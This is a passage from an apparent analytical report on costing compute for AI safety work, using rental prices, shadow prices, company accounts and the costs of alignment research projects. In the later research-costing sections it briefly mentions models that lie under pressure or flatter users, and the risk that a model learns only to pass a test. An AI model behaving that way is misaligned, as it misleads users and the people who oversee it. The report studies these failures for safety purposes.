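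Averages over several chip types can also mislead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the latest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes the B200, which Tunguz says reached the market only in September 2025, so a good part of the rise comes from more expensive chips being added.

The next table reduces these prices to three rates for each chip.

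| Chip and period | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, second half of 2023 | $2.65 | $3.00 | $6.60 |
| A100, second half of 2023 (derived) | $1.05 | $1.55 | $2.15 |
| H100, October 2026 | $2.10 | $2.75 | $6.00 |
| B200, April to August 2026 | $3.75 | $5.65 | $8.60 |

For the H100 in 2023, the low and middle rates come from one-year contracts and the high rate from the composite. For the H100 in October 2026, the middle rate is the price of completed rentals and the high rate is Amazon's price for prepaid blocks. The low rate is the bottom of April's range for one-year contracts, so it suits a developer with a slightly older contract. For the B200, the low and high rates are CCIR's from April, and the middle rate is Silicon Data's from August.

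The A100 rates for 2023 are estimates based on that year's H100 contract prices and the ratio between A100 and H100 prices in April 2026, when an A100 cost 40% to 65% as much as an H100 of the same grade. The true 2023 rates may well have been higher, because the A100 was only one generation old then.

### When the market price is the right price

The case for using a market price inside a company goes back to Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956), which examines what one division should charge another for something it could also sell outside the company. As Baldenius explains in *Internal Pricing* (2009), Hirshleifer's answer was the cost of supplying one more unit, including what the company loses by giving up an outside sale. If the outside market is competitive, the right charge is the market price.

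In an AI company, the group that runs the data centres is the selling division and the safety team is the buyer. Suppose anyone can rent an H100, or rent one out, for $2.74 an hour. If a safety experiment is worth only $2 per GPU-hour to the company, the company should skip it and rent out the chips. If the experiment is worth $4, the company should run it, and it can rent replacements at $2.74 if another team needs the hours. Each GPU-hour the safety team uses costs the company $2.74, either in lost rent or in replacements, so nobody has to work out what every other team's jobs are worth. Baldenius notes that head offices rarely have that information.

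The argument assumes that the company can rent chips out at about the same price it would pay to rent them. If it could rent out its chips for $2.50 an hour but had to pay $3.50 for replacements, the cost of an hour would range from $2.50, if the chips would otherwise have been rented out, to $3.50, if the company had to replace them.

The opportunity cost of compute also depends on the quantity used. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006), in *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms*, study a company with limited capacity that is big enough to affect the outside price. To sell one more unit outside, it must lower its price a little on everything it sells there, so the extra sale brings in less than the market price. The company should charge its own divisions this smaller amount. The right discount is one divided by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales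 rise when the price falls by 1%. If a developer could rent out 4% more chips by cutting its price by 1%, the discount would be a quarter, and the cost of an hour would fall from $2.74 to about $2.06. Such effects matter mainly for large shares of a fleet.

### Could a developer sublet its chips, or replace them?

AI companies sometimes rent out their chips, as with Colossus 1, and SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants who split up their clusters and sublet them. Large cloud providers also lease capacity from smaller ones and resell it to AI developers.

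However, a developer can't count on being able to rent out every chip at the market rate. A lease may forbid subletting, and outsiders can seldom check because most of these contracts are private. AI companies often have a say in the design of the clusters they lease for four or five years, including the storage and networking, so another tenant may find them less useful. The tenant who would pay most for a whole cluster may be a direct competitor, and the rent does not include whatever the developer loses by helping that company.

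In early 2026, renting out chips was much easier than replacing them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers were trying to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour each. A developer that moved 1,000 chips to safety work that March could easily have rented them out at $2.35 an hour each, but probably couldn't have rented another 1,000 at that price. In such a market, the contract rate is a minimum estimate of the opportunity cost. If the developer had more valuable work waiting, the cost was the chips' shadow price, meaning what they would have been worth in that work.

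Before late 2025 the condition was easier to meet, because providers had spare chips and competed for customers. A rental rate from that period is a better estimate of what a modest safety project cost.

The outside market also has to be large enough for a developer to rent chips from it or to it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. The world had around 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at that date was 340,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the larger figure (calculated).

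That makes the rental rate plausible even for large safety programmes, though much of the outside capacity is not for rent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and they use many of their chips for tasks like recommending posts and advertisements.

The outside market may also shrink relative to the leading AI companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, moving a tenth of their chips into or out of the rental market would change the rental price.

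### What the chips cost their owner

A company that owns its chips might prefer to price safety work at its own cost per chip-hour. An H100 bought for $25,000 to $35,000, the range Spheron found in July 2026, costs $0.57 to $0.80 an hour if the owner writes it off evenly over five years. That excludes the server, the building and the electricity.

Epoch AI's figures for a whole data centre include them. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. SemiAnalysis calculates that a gigawatt powers about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model. The site therefore costs about $79,000 per chip to build and about $1,900 per chip a year to run. The table spreads these costs over every hour of the year (calculated).

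| Period over which the owner writes off the site | Owner's cost per GB300-hour | Cost of 720,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.23 | $2.32 million |
| 4 years | $2.47 | $1.78 million |
| 5 years | $2.02 | $1.46 million |
| 6 years | $1.72 | $1.24 million |

The same number of hours on a B200, an older and slower chip, would cost $4.07 million to rent at the August 2026 rate of $5.65 an hour. If the owner writes off the hardware over five years, the owner's cost is just over a third of the rent.

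Some of that gap arises because the simple calculation leaves out financing and idle time. If the owner pays 10% a year to finance the site, and half the building cost is outstanding on average, each hour costs about $0.45 more. If jobs occupy the chips only 80% of the time, the five-year cost rises to about $3.09 per hour of use. But a building lasts much longer than the chips inside it, so writing both off over five years overstates the cost.

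The rest of the gap covers the provider's selling costs and profit, and the extra that tenants will pay when chips are scarce. It is probably much smaller on long leases. SemiAnalysis reports that providers typically earn a return of 10% to 20% a year on four- and five-year deals with AI companies, which would put those rents well below the short-term rate. A developer planning its safety budget several years ahead can reasonably use a figure close to the owner's cost, because it has time to build or lease more capacity. That figure is too low for a project this month if a tenant would pay the market rate.

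The owner's cost is even less reliable because it depends on the chosen write-off period. Some companies write their chips off over six years, while critics have argued for about three. Rents in 2026 were more consistent with the longer period. By a16z's calculation, they were 9% to 143% higher, depending on the chip, than writing the chips off evenly over six years would imply. If a company bought H100s in mid-2023 and wrote them off over three years, they had no book value left by October 2026. The company could then charge a safety team for running costs alone, about $80,000 for 720,000 GPU-hours at the 11 cents an hour estimated earlier, while a tenant would have paid $1.97 million for the same hours.

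## Pricing safety compute by what the chips would otherwise have earned

Rental rates understate the cost of safety compute when a developer is short of chips and can't quickly rent more. The safety team then takes chip hours from customers or other researchers, and each hour costs the company its shadow price, which is the value the hour would have had in its best other use. No company publishes this figure, but an analyst can estimate it from product prices, company accounts and evidence about which jobs a company turns away.

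### Deriving the shadow price

Suppose a company has 8,000 GPU-hours a day to divide between customers and model research, and runs the most valuable jobs first. The table shows an assumed value per GPU-hour, after subtracting running costs, for each successive 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours given to this use | Serving customers | Model research |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | $12 | $10 |
| Second 1,000 | $9 | $8 |
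| Third 1,000 | $7 | $6 |
| Fourth 1,000 | $5 | $5 |
| Fifth 1,000 | $3 | $4 |
| Sixth 1,000 | $1 | $2 |

The company gets the most value, $62,000 a day, by filling the first four rows of both columns. The last hour is then worth $5 in either use. If it were worth $7 with customers and $4 in research, the company would gain $3 by moving an hour from research to customers, and it would keep moving hours until the two values were equal.

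The company chooses hours h₁ and h₂ to maximise V₁(h₁) + V₂(h₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the total values of the two uses and h₁ + h₂ cannot exceed the capacity K. At the best division, V₁′(h₁) = V₂′(h₂) = λ, where V′ is the value of one more hour in a given use and λ is the shadow price.

A safety project that uses 1,000 GPU-hours displaces work worth $5 an hour, so it costs $5,000. An analyst who used the average value of serving, $8.25 an hour, would overstate the cost by 65%. Larger projects cost more per hour because they also displace more valuable work. A project of 4,000 GPU-hours displaces 1,000 hours of work at each of $5, $5, $6 and $7 an hour, so it costs $23,000.

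Now suppose the company can rent as many chips as it likes at $2.75 an hour, roughly the October 2026 rate for an H100. It rents another 2,000 GPU-hours for the work in the fifth row but none for the sixth, which is worth less than the rent. The shadow price falls to $2.75 because the company can rent a replacement for any hour the safety team takes. If no chips are available to rent, the shadow price stays at $5. If demand drops so far that the company has work for only 5,000 of its 8,000 GPU-hours, an extra hour of capacity is worth nothing, and safety work costs only the extra electricity.

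A real developer has several shadow prices, because its chips are not all suited to the same work. Tom's Hardware reports that the mixture of chip types in Colossus 1 made it inefficient for training, and that xAI moved its main training work to Colossus 2 while Anthropic used the older site to run models. A red-teaming campaign on Colossus 1 would therefore take capacity from customers rather than from a training run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic has reduced this problem with software that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The more easily a company can move jobs between chips, the closer together its shadow prices will be.

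### What an hour of serving customers brings in

If safety work displaces customers, the value of a GPU-hour is:

tokens served per GPU-hour × net price per token × chance of sale − other serving costs

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge per million tokens. The net price is what the developer keeps after discounts and resellers' fees. The chance of sale is the probability that a paying customer would have used the hour. Other serving costs include only costs that the sale would have added, such as payment processing. Electricity roughly cancels out, because a safety job uses it too.

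Anthropic and OpenAI publish their token prices but not how many tokens a chip serves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published both in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), which covers 24 hours in late February. Its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. That comes to 43,536 GPU-hours. The models received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which the system had already processed and stored, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The hourly figures below use these totals and R1's list prices.

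| Type of token | Tokens per GPU-hour | Price per million | Revenue per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in storage | 7.86 million | $0.14 | $1.10 |
| New input | 6.11 million | $0.55 | $3.36 |
| Output | 3.86 million | $2.19 | $8.45 |
| Total | | | $12.91 |

The $12.91 is about six and a half times the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for rent. But DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because V3 cost less than R1, people could use the website and app for free, and customers paid less at night. The next table applies the full formula to the safety team from earlier sections, which holds 1,000 chips for 30 days. All the inputs except the $12.91 are assumptions.

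| Situation | Share of list price kept | Chance of sale | Other serving costs | Value per GPU-hour | Cost of 720,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour sold at list price | 100% | 100% | none | $12.91 | $9.3 million |
| Strong demand, some sales through resellers | 83% | 80% | $0.30 | $8.27 | $6.0 million |
| Heavy discounts, half the hours sold | 50% | 50% | $0.30 | $2.93 | $2.1 million |
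| Little unmet demand | 83% | 10% | $0.30 | $0.77 | $0.6 million |

The 83% comes from Anthropic's experience with resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that these services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase equals about 17% of all revenue. If it all went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35% of what they sold (calculated), and an hour of chip time serving their customers would then be worth much less to Anthropic than an hour sold directly.

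The number of tokens per GPU-hour has to be an average over all the chips involved. Each DeepSeek machine producing output wrote about 14,800 tokens a second, or 6.66 million an hour per chip. Other machines were reading the prompts, so the average over the whole system was only 3.86 million. Applying the faster rate to every chip would overstate output by more than 70%.

R1 dates from January 2025, and its figures shouldn't be applied to a current model because prices and efficiency change quickly. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% through a lower price and better efficiency. If customers pay 40% less per task, a chip has to complete two-thirds more tasks an hour to earn the same amount. Contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and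 third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### Checking the result against Anthropic's accounts

Company accounts offer a rough check on estimates built up from tokens. Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, and updated them on November 2. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue and $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026. That is $1.82 of revenue for every dollar of compute and infrastructure expenses.

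The $1.82 average spreads revenue over all of Anthropic's computing, including research. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, so Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. Subtracting another $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partner fees leaves about $5.50 per dollar (both ratios are calculated). For a safety project that displaces customers, $5.50 is a better starting point than $1.82.

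Converting this into a price per GPU-hour requires the size of Anthropic's fleet, which the company doesn't disclose. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet had 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At that size, it would have supplied about 5.2 billion GPU-hours over the next six months, at an average cost of $1.73 each. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing in every use, about 1.4 billion of those hours went to serving customers, and each earned about $9.50 after partner fees and marketing. The fleet was almost certainly growing, though, and if it averaged one and a half times its December size, each hour spent serving customers earned about $6.30.

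The range of $6.30 to $9.50 is two to three and a half times the October rental rate for an H100. It includes the $8.27 figure from DeepSeek's data under strong demand, although the two companies sell different models at different prices and the agreement must be partly luck. An estimate far above $9.50 for Anthropic in 2026 would mean that the customers it turned away would have paid more than the ones it served.

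### Why the average is not the marginal value

The value of one more hour of chip time can differ greatly from the average, and Anthropic's quarterly figures show how unstable the relationship between revenue and compute expenses is. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and a 77.4% rise in compute expenses to $9.863 billion. The table's figures for the other quarters are calculated from these numbers and the half-year totals.

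| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Added revenue per added compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 | – |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 | $3.14 |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | $1.26 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $3.14 for each extra dollar of computing in the second quarter, but by only $1.26 in the third. Neither figure isolates the value of an extra dollar of computing, because Anthropic also released new models, changed its prices and put much of the new computing into research. Still, an analyst who relied on the second quarter's average revenue per dollar of computing would have expected the next $4.3 billion of computing to bring in $8.9 billion, but revenue grew by $5.4 billion.

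Today's revenue also depends on computing that the company paid for earlier. According to the blogger thezvi, who quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion, or 63 cents of revenue per dollar of computing. Much of that computing went into models that customers paid for in 2026, so the ratio doesn't show that an hour on its chips was worth less than the rent.

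What the chips would have earned also depends on how customers pay. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. If such a customer wants more of Claude and Anthropic can't supply it, Anthropic loses that sale right away. Monthly subscribers have already paid when they reach a usage limit, so relaxing the weekly limits Anthropic announced in July 2025 would bring in nothing immediately, though it might persuade some subscribers to keep their plans or buy larger ones.

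Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion (calculated). If a safety project displaced only those customers, the company would lose revenue it was already trying to give up.

### What buying expensive capacity reveals

The best evidence of a chip's marginal value is the price a company pays for more chips when it runs short. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that it expected to use more in the near term. Anthropic knew this compute cost much more than its long-term capacity, so it presumably expected the compute to be worth at least its price.

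Anthropic hasn't said how large the premium was. Suppose its multi-year contracts cost $2 per GPU-hour and short-term capacity cost $4. The $5.0 billion would then have bought about a third of Anthropic's hours, and the average price would have been $2.68 per hour. But an extra hour would still have cost $4, so an analyst who used the average would have priced safety compute a third too low.

Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter. Neither company's filing connects the two sums. If they are the same purchase, the short-term price is the price of the SpaceX deal, which came to at most $5.71 per GPU-hour in the earlier estimate based on Colossus 1.

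The short-term price also limits the cost of a small safety project, as long as more chips are available at that price, because Anthropic would buy replacements rather than turn away customers worth $9 an hour. In March 2026, providers had almost nothing left to rent, so a developer couldn't count on finding replacements, and the cost of a safety project could rise to the full value of the lost sales.

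### What safety work really displaces

A safety team at Anthropic may be competing for chips mainly with other researchers, rather than with customers as the calculation has assumed so far, because the company spends at least two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and its own use of Claude. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company assigns the chips in its single pool to wherever they are most productive. If it does this well, the last chip-hour is worth the same in research as in serving customers, and the analyst can use the value of serving for both. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it assigns the chips.

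*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, describes how OpenAI divides its chips, based on interviews with 10 current and former employees. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on large language models were often refused, or received too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt short of resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data, left in January after leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, according to people close to him.

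OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed the general picture and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing and investment. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give most of its chips to foundational research on language models and still refuse them to other kinds of research. Former employees who didn't get the chips they wanted may also exaggerate the value of their projects.

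When researchers must apply to executives for computing power, the cost of a safety project depends on which request the executives would have approved next. If they protect ChatGPT and the main training runs, the displaced work is probably a smaller experiment, perhaps like the ones they were already refusing. Its value could be far below $9 an hour. It could also be higher, because executives may reject a good project if they disagree with the science behind it. In Tworek's case, people familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred a different approach.

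An analyst inside the company could improve on this guesswork with the list of refused and delayed requests. For each month, the list would show which jobs were waiting, how many GPU-hours they needed and what their teams expected from them. Those expectations would be optimistic, but the analyst could compare them with the results of similar projects that went ahead. An outsider usually has to calculate the cost for both kinds of displaced work.

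### Putting a price on slower research

Lost research reduces later revenue if better models would have attracted more customers. A simple estimate multiplies the delay by the value of being earlier:

cost per GPU-hour = exponent ÷ research GPU-hours per month × value of one month's lead

The exponent comes from Gan's model and measures how much the pace of research depends on computing. With an exponent of 0.5, losing 1% of the research chips slows progress by about 0.5%.

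By Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025, Anthropic's chips supplied about 857 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If two-thirds of those hours went to research, a safety project of 720,000 GPU-hours would use about 0.13% of the research total and delay progress by 27 minutes.

The value of a month's lead is harder to estimate. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's monthly revenue rose by about $0.6 billion each month. If this growth came entirely from better models, and a one-month delay would have kept revenue one month behind for a year, Anthropic would have lost about $7.2 billion in revenue. It kept about 66% of its revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing in the first half of the year, so the loss after those expenses would have been about $4.75 billion. The 27 minutes' share of that loss is $3.0 million, or $4.16 for each of the project's 720,000 GPU-hours.

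Other reasonable assumptions give very different results. If the exponent is 0.2, better models account for a quarter of the growth, the delay matters for six months, and the fleet is twice as large, the cost falls to about 10 cents per GPU-hour. With the original fleet, an exponent of 0.8, and a delay that matters for two years, it rises to about $13. The cost of the whole project ranges from about $75,000 to $9.6 million.

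More revenue data wouldn't narrow this range much, because people disagree about what caused the growth. Thezvi attributes part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to its models being weaker than its rivals', and expects growth to recover after Opus 5.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* considers another explanation, that demand for Claude's coding tool and other products may be close to saturation. Delaying a model is expensive if thezvi is right, but if demand is saturated, a better model might bring in little extra revenue, and lost research would cost less.

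The calculation also assumes that many small delays add up evenly. In practice, a few chips may make no difference to a training run, or may decide whether a competitor releases a similar model first. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, valuing the pace of research by a year of revenue may greatly understate its importance to the company. But small safety projects would still account for only a tiny part of any delay, and nobody can say which one changed the outcome.

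Because of these problems, the rental rate is a better main estimate of the cost of displaced research than $4.16. The research calculation is still useful for testing how high or low that cost might be.

### Can safety teams use chips that nobody else wants?

A common objection to these prices is that much safety work could run at night, when fewer customers are online. DeepSeek, for example, used 278 machines at peak and 226.75 on average. Had it kept all 278 available, about 18% of their time would have been spare, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. Using those hours for safety would have cost about $1,100 a day at the earlier running-cost estimate of 11 cents per GPU-hour. At R1's full list prices, the same hours would have been worth $127,000 (both calculated).

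Evaluations suit this arrangement well because a team can split a large test into thousands of short jobs, pause when customers return and continue the next night.

But DeepSeek moved its machines to research and training at night. The opportunity cost of giving them to a safety team would have been the value of that work, which is uncertain. DeepSeek also cut R1's price by 75% for eight quiet hours a day to sell more tokens. If that drew enough customers to fill the chips, each chip would still have earned $3.23 an hour, more than the rent DeepSeek assumed.

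Even without competition from researchers, the computing available in quiet hours is limited. Serving paying customers takes at most 27% of Anthropic's computing. If its customer demand followed DeepSeek's daily pattern, the spare hours would come to about 5% of the fleet's computing time. That could be enough for a modest programme of evaluations, but not to meet a promise of 20%. Some safety work also can't be limited to quiet hours. An experiment that trains a large model may need the same chips without interruption for weeks, and testers working to a release date may need chips during the day.

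A developer can use its scheduling system to check whether an hour was spare. If a safety job runs at the lowest priority, starts only when no other job is waiting, and gives up its chips whenever another job needs them, the right price for its computing time is the cost of the electricity. To make safety testing cheaper, the developer could keep interruptible tests ready for spare hours and reserve daytime chips for work that needs them.

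### When the company has bought too much

The same question arises on a much larger scale if a developer has committed to more chips than it can use. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through 2033, however much capacity it uses. Its customers have made fewer commitments to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could put heavy pressure on margins if demand slows. In an earlier interview cited by Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a company could go bankrupt if it bought chips for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grew only fivefold.

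These take-or-pay contracts affect the price of safety work only when demand is too low to keep all the chips busy. Safety work on an idle chip then costs only electricity if the company must pay for the chip anyway. If the company could end the contract, as with SpaceXAI from 2027, keeping the chip for safety work costs the rent it could have saved.

At $6.30 to $9.50 per GPU-hour, 30 days on the team's 1,000 chips cost $4.5 million to $6.8 million if the chips would otherwise have served waiting customers. In a slump, they would cost about $2.0 million if Anthropic could have returned the chips and saved $2.75 per GPU-hour, or about $80,000 if it could not. A company that expects a slump therefore has reason to prepare safety projects in advance, because it may have only a few months before demand recovers or researchers find other uses for the spare chips.

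## Costing alignment research and what it returns to the company

An analyst can estimate the computing cost of a research project if its paper gives either the chips and hours used or the total amount of arithmetic. If the research also makes the company's models more useful or easier to sell, the company loses less than this gross cost.

### From a paper to a price

If a paper gives only the total arithmetic, the analyst works out how long H100s would take to do it:

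H100-hours = petaflop/s-days × 24 ÷ (peak speed in petaflop/s × utilisation)

A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second. An H100's peak speed is about 1 petaflop/s at 16-bit precision, so at an assumed 40% utilisation, one petaflop/s-day takes about 60 H100-hours.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, and then trained it with a reward based on contractors' rankings of its answers. For the largest version, the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reward stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

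The two stages come to about 3,900 H100-hours, or 1.8% of the compute for GPT-3's original training. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, the middle rate for October 2026, they would cost about $10,700, and repeating GPT-3's original training would cost about $600,000 (both calculated). OpenAI did the work on older chips. On A100s, which have about a third of the H100's peak speed, it would take roughly 12,500 GPU-hours, or $19,000 at the hourly rate of $1.55 estimated earlier for late 2023.

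Estimating the compute from the size of the datasets is less reliable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the stage that uses contractors' rankings at about 0.2% of the compute for GPT-3's original training, but the 60 petaflop/s-days OpenAI reported are 1.6%. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's figure covers a version that also trained on ordinary text to preserve the model's other skills.

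The $10,700 covers only the final runs. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't say what fraction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent ten times as much on research computing in 2024 as on final training runs. Multiplying InstructGPT's final runs by ten gives 39,000 H100-hours, or $107,000. This is probably too high for one project, because the company-wide ratio also includes synthetic data and unreleased models.

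Interpretability research can need more chips. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting variants. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate parts, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret them. One mid-sized autoencoder was trained on 8 billion tokens using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which took 45 milliseconds to process each batch of 4,096 tokens. That comes to about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. A TPUv3 has roughly an eighth of an H100's peak speed, so the training was equivalent to about 24 H100-hours, which would cost $66 at $2.75 per hour.

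The whole project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which is at least 728 petaflop/s-days or 43,700 H100-hours. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree if Google trained that model on about 8 trillion tokens, as it reported.

GPU-hours leave out the cost of storing the project's 20 pebibytes of data. At an illustrative 1 cent per gigabyte a month, an outside customer would pay $225,000 a month, more than the chips would cost. But Google owns its disks, and Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper for them than generating it again. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the successor project stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. If its computing grew in the same proportion, it used about 210,000 H100-hours, or $590,000. The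 true figure may be higher, because *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes tools that span several layers of a model, which need more computing and memory.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten known failures, such as lying under pressure or flattering the user, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory.

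The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At about half a GPU-hour each, training them took about 800 GPU-hours. This includes the failed attempts but not the computing used to score the results. It also seems to omit some side experiments, one of which trained 453 more methods. If every agent held a chip for the full 48 hours, the project reserved 2,400 GPU-hours, three times the training figure.

In two larger experiments, 12 agents with eight H100s each worked for seven days on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 did the same on a model with 72 billion. Each experiment used 12 × 8 × 168 = 16,128 GPU-hours.

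The table prices all four projects at October 2026 H100 rates, so it shows what the same computing would cost to repeat.

| Project | H100-equivalent hours | At $2.10 | At $2.75 | At $6.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final runs | 3,900 | $8,200 | $10,700 | $23,400 |
| Gemma Scope | 43,700 | $91,700 | $120,000 | $262,000 |
| Automated researchers, small models, training only | 800 | $1,700 | $2,200 | $4,800 |
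| Automated researchers, two week-long runs | 32,300 | $67,700 | $88,700 | $194,000 |

These are small amounts for a leading developer. Anthropic's fleet, at its estimated size in December 2025, could supply enough GPU-hours for both week-long runs in under two minutes.

Research on a company's own frontier models could cost much more. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 ways of training an early version of Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. Its best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. At $2.75 per H100-hour, the experiment would have cost $82,500 if it used 500 chips throughout, or $825,000 if it used 5,000, though both chip counts are assumptions.

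### When chips replace researchers

Some safety research needs few chips because people do most of the work. Someone has to decide what counts as deception, design a test for it, and read the results closely enough to tell whether a model has really improved or has only learned to pass the test. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week costs $6,000, the same as renting 13 H100s day and night for that week, so a researcher who uses fewer chips than that costs more than the chips do.

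Their comparison with human researchers is an extreme case, because the ideas may have cost far more than the computing power needed to test them. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had up to eight hours for each idea, at a total cost of up to $36,000. Testing each idea with three 30-minute training runs would take 45 GPU-hours, or $124.

An agent costs about $4 an hour at the prices customers pay for Claude. It can also work all week, which changes how a research budget divides between people and chips:

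| One week of research with eight H100s | Researcher or agent | Chips at $2.75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 40 hours | $6,000 | $3,696 | $9,696 |
| AI agent, 168 hours | $672 | $3,696 | $4,368 |

Chips account for 38% of the cost of the human's week. Computing accounts for the whole cost of the agent's week, because the $672 also pays for chips that run Claude. The cost of one human week would pay for 2.2 agents for a week, and they would use about 18 H100s instead of eight. Automation can therefore make research cheaper while increasing its demand for chips.

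The $4 per agent-hour is a selling price, so it is the right cost if the agents use computing power that waiting customers would otherwise buy. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which suggests that running an agent costs the company closer to 60 cents an hour. At that rate, the 2,400 agent-hours in the small-model study would cost about $1,400 instead of $9,600. At either rate, counting only the training chips leaves out a large part of the computing.

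Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on an earlier experiment in which nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the middle of April's range for one-year H100 contracts, the whole sum would have bought 7,500 GPU-hours. The real number must be lower, because part of the money went to running the agents.

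The agents outperformed the humans in both studies, but the tasks suited the agents. Anthropic reports that in the August study, the best automated method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The humans could not test and revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. Both studies also used automatic scores, which much alignment research lacks.

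### What the company gets back

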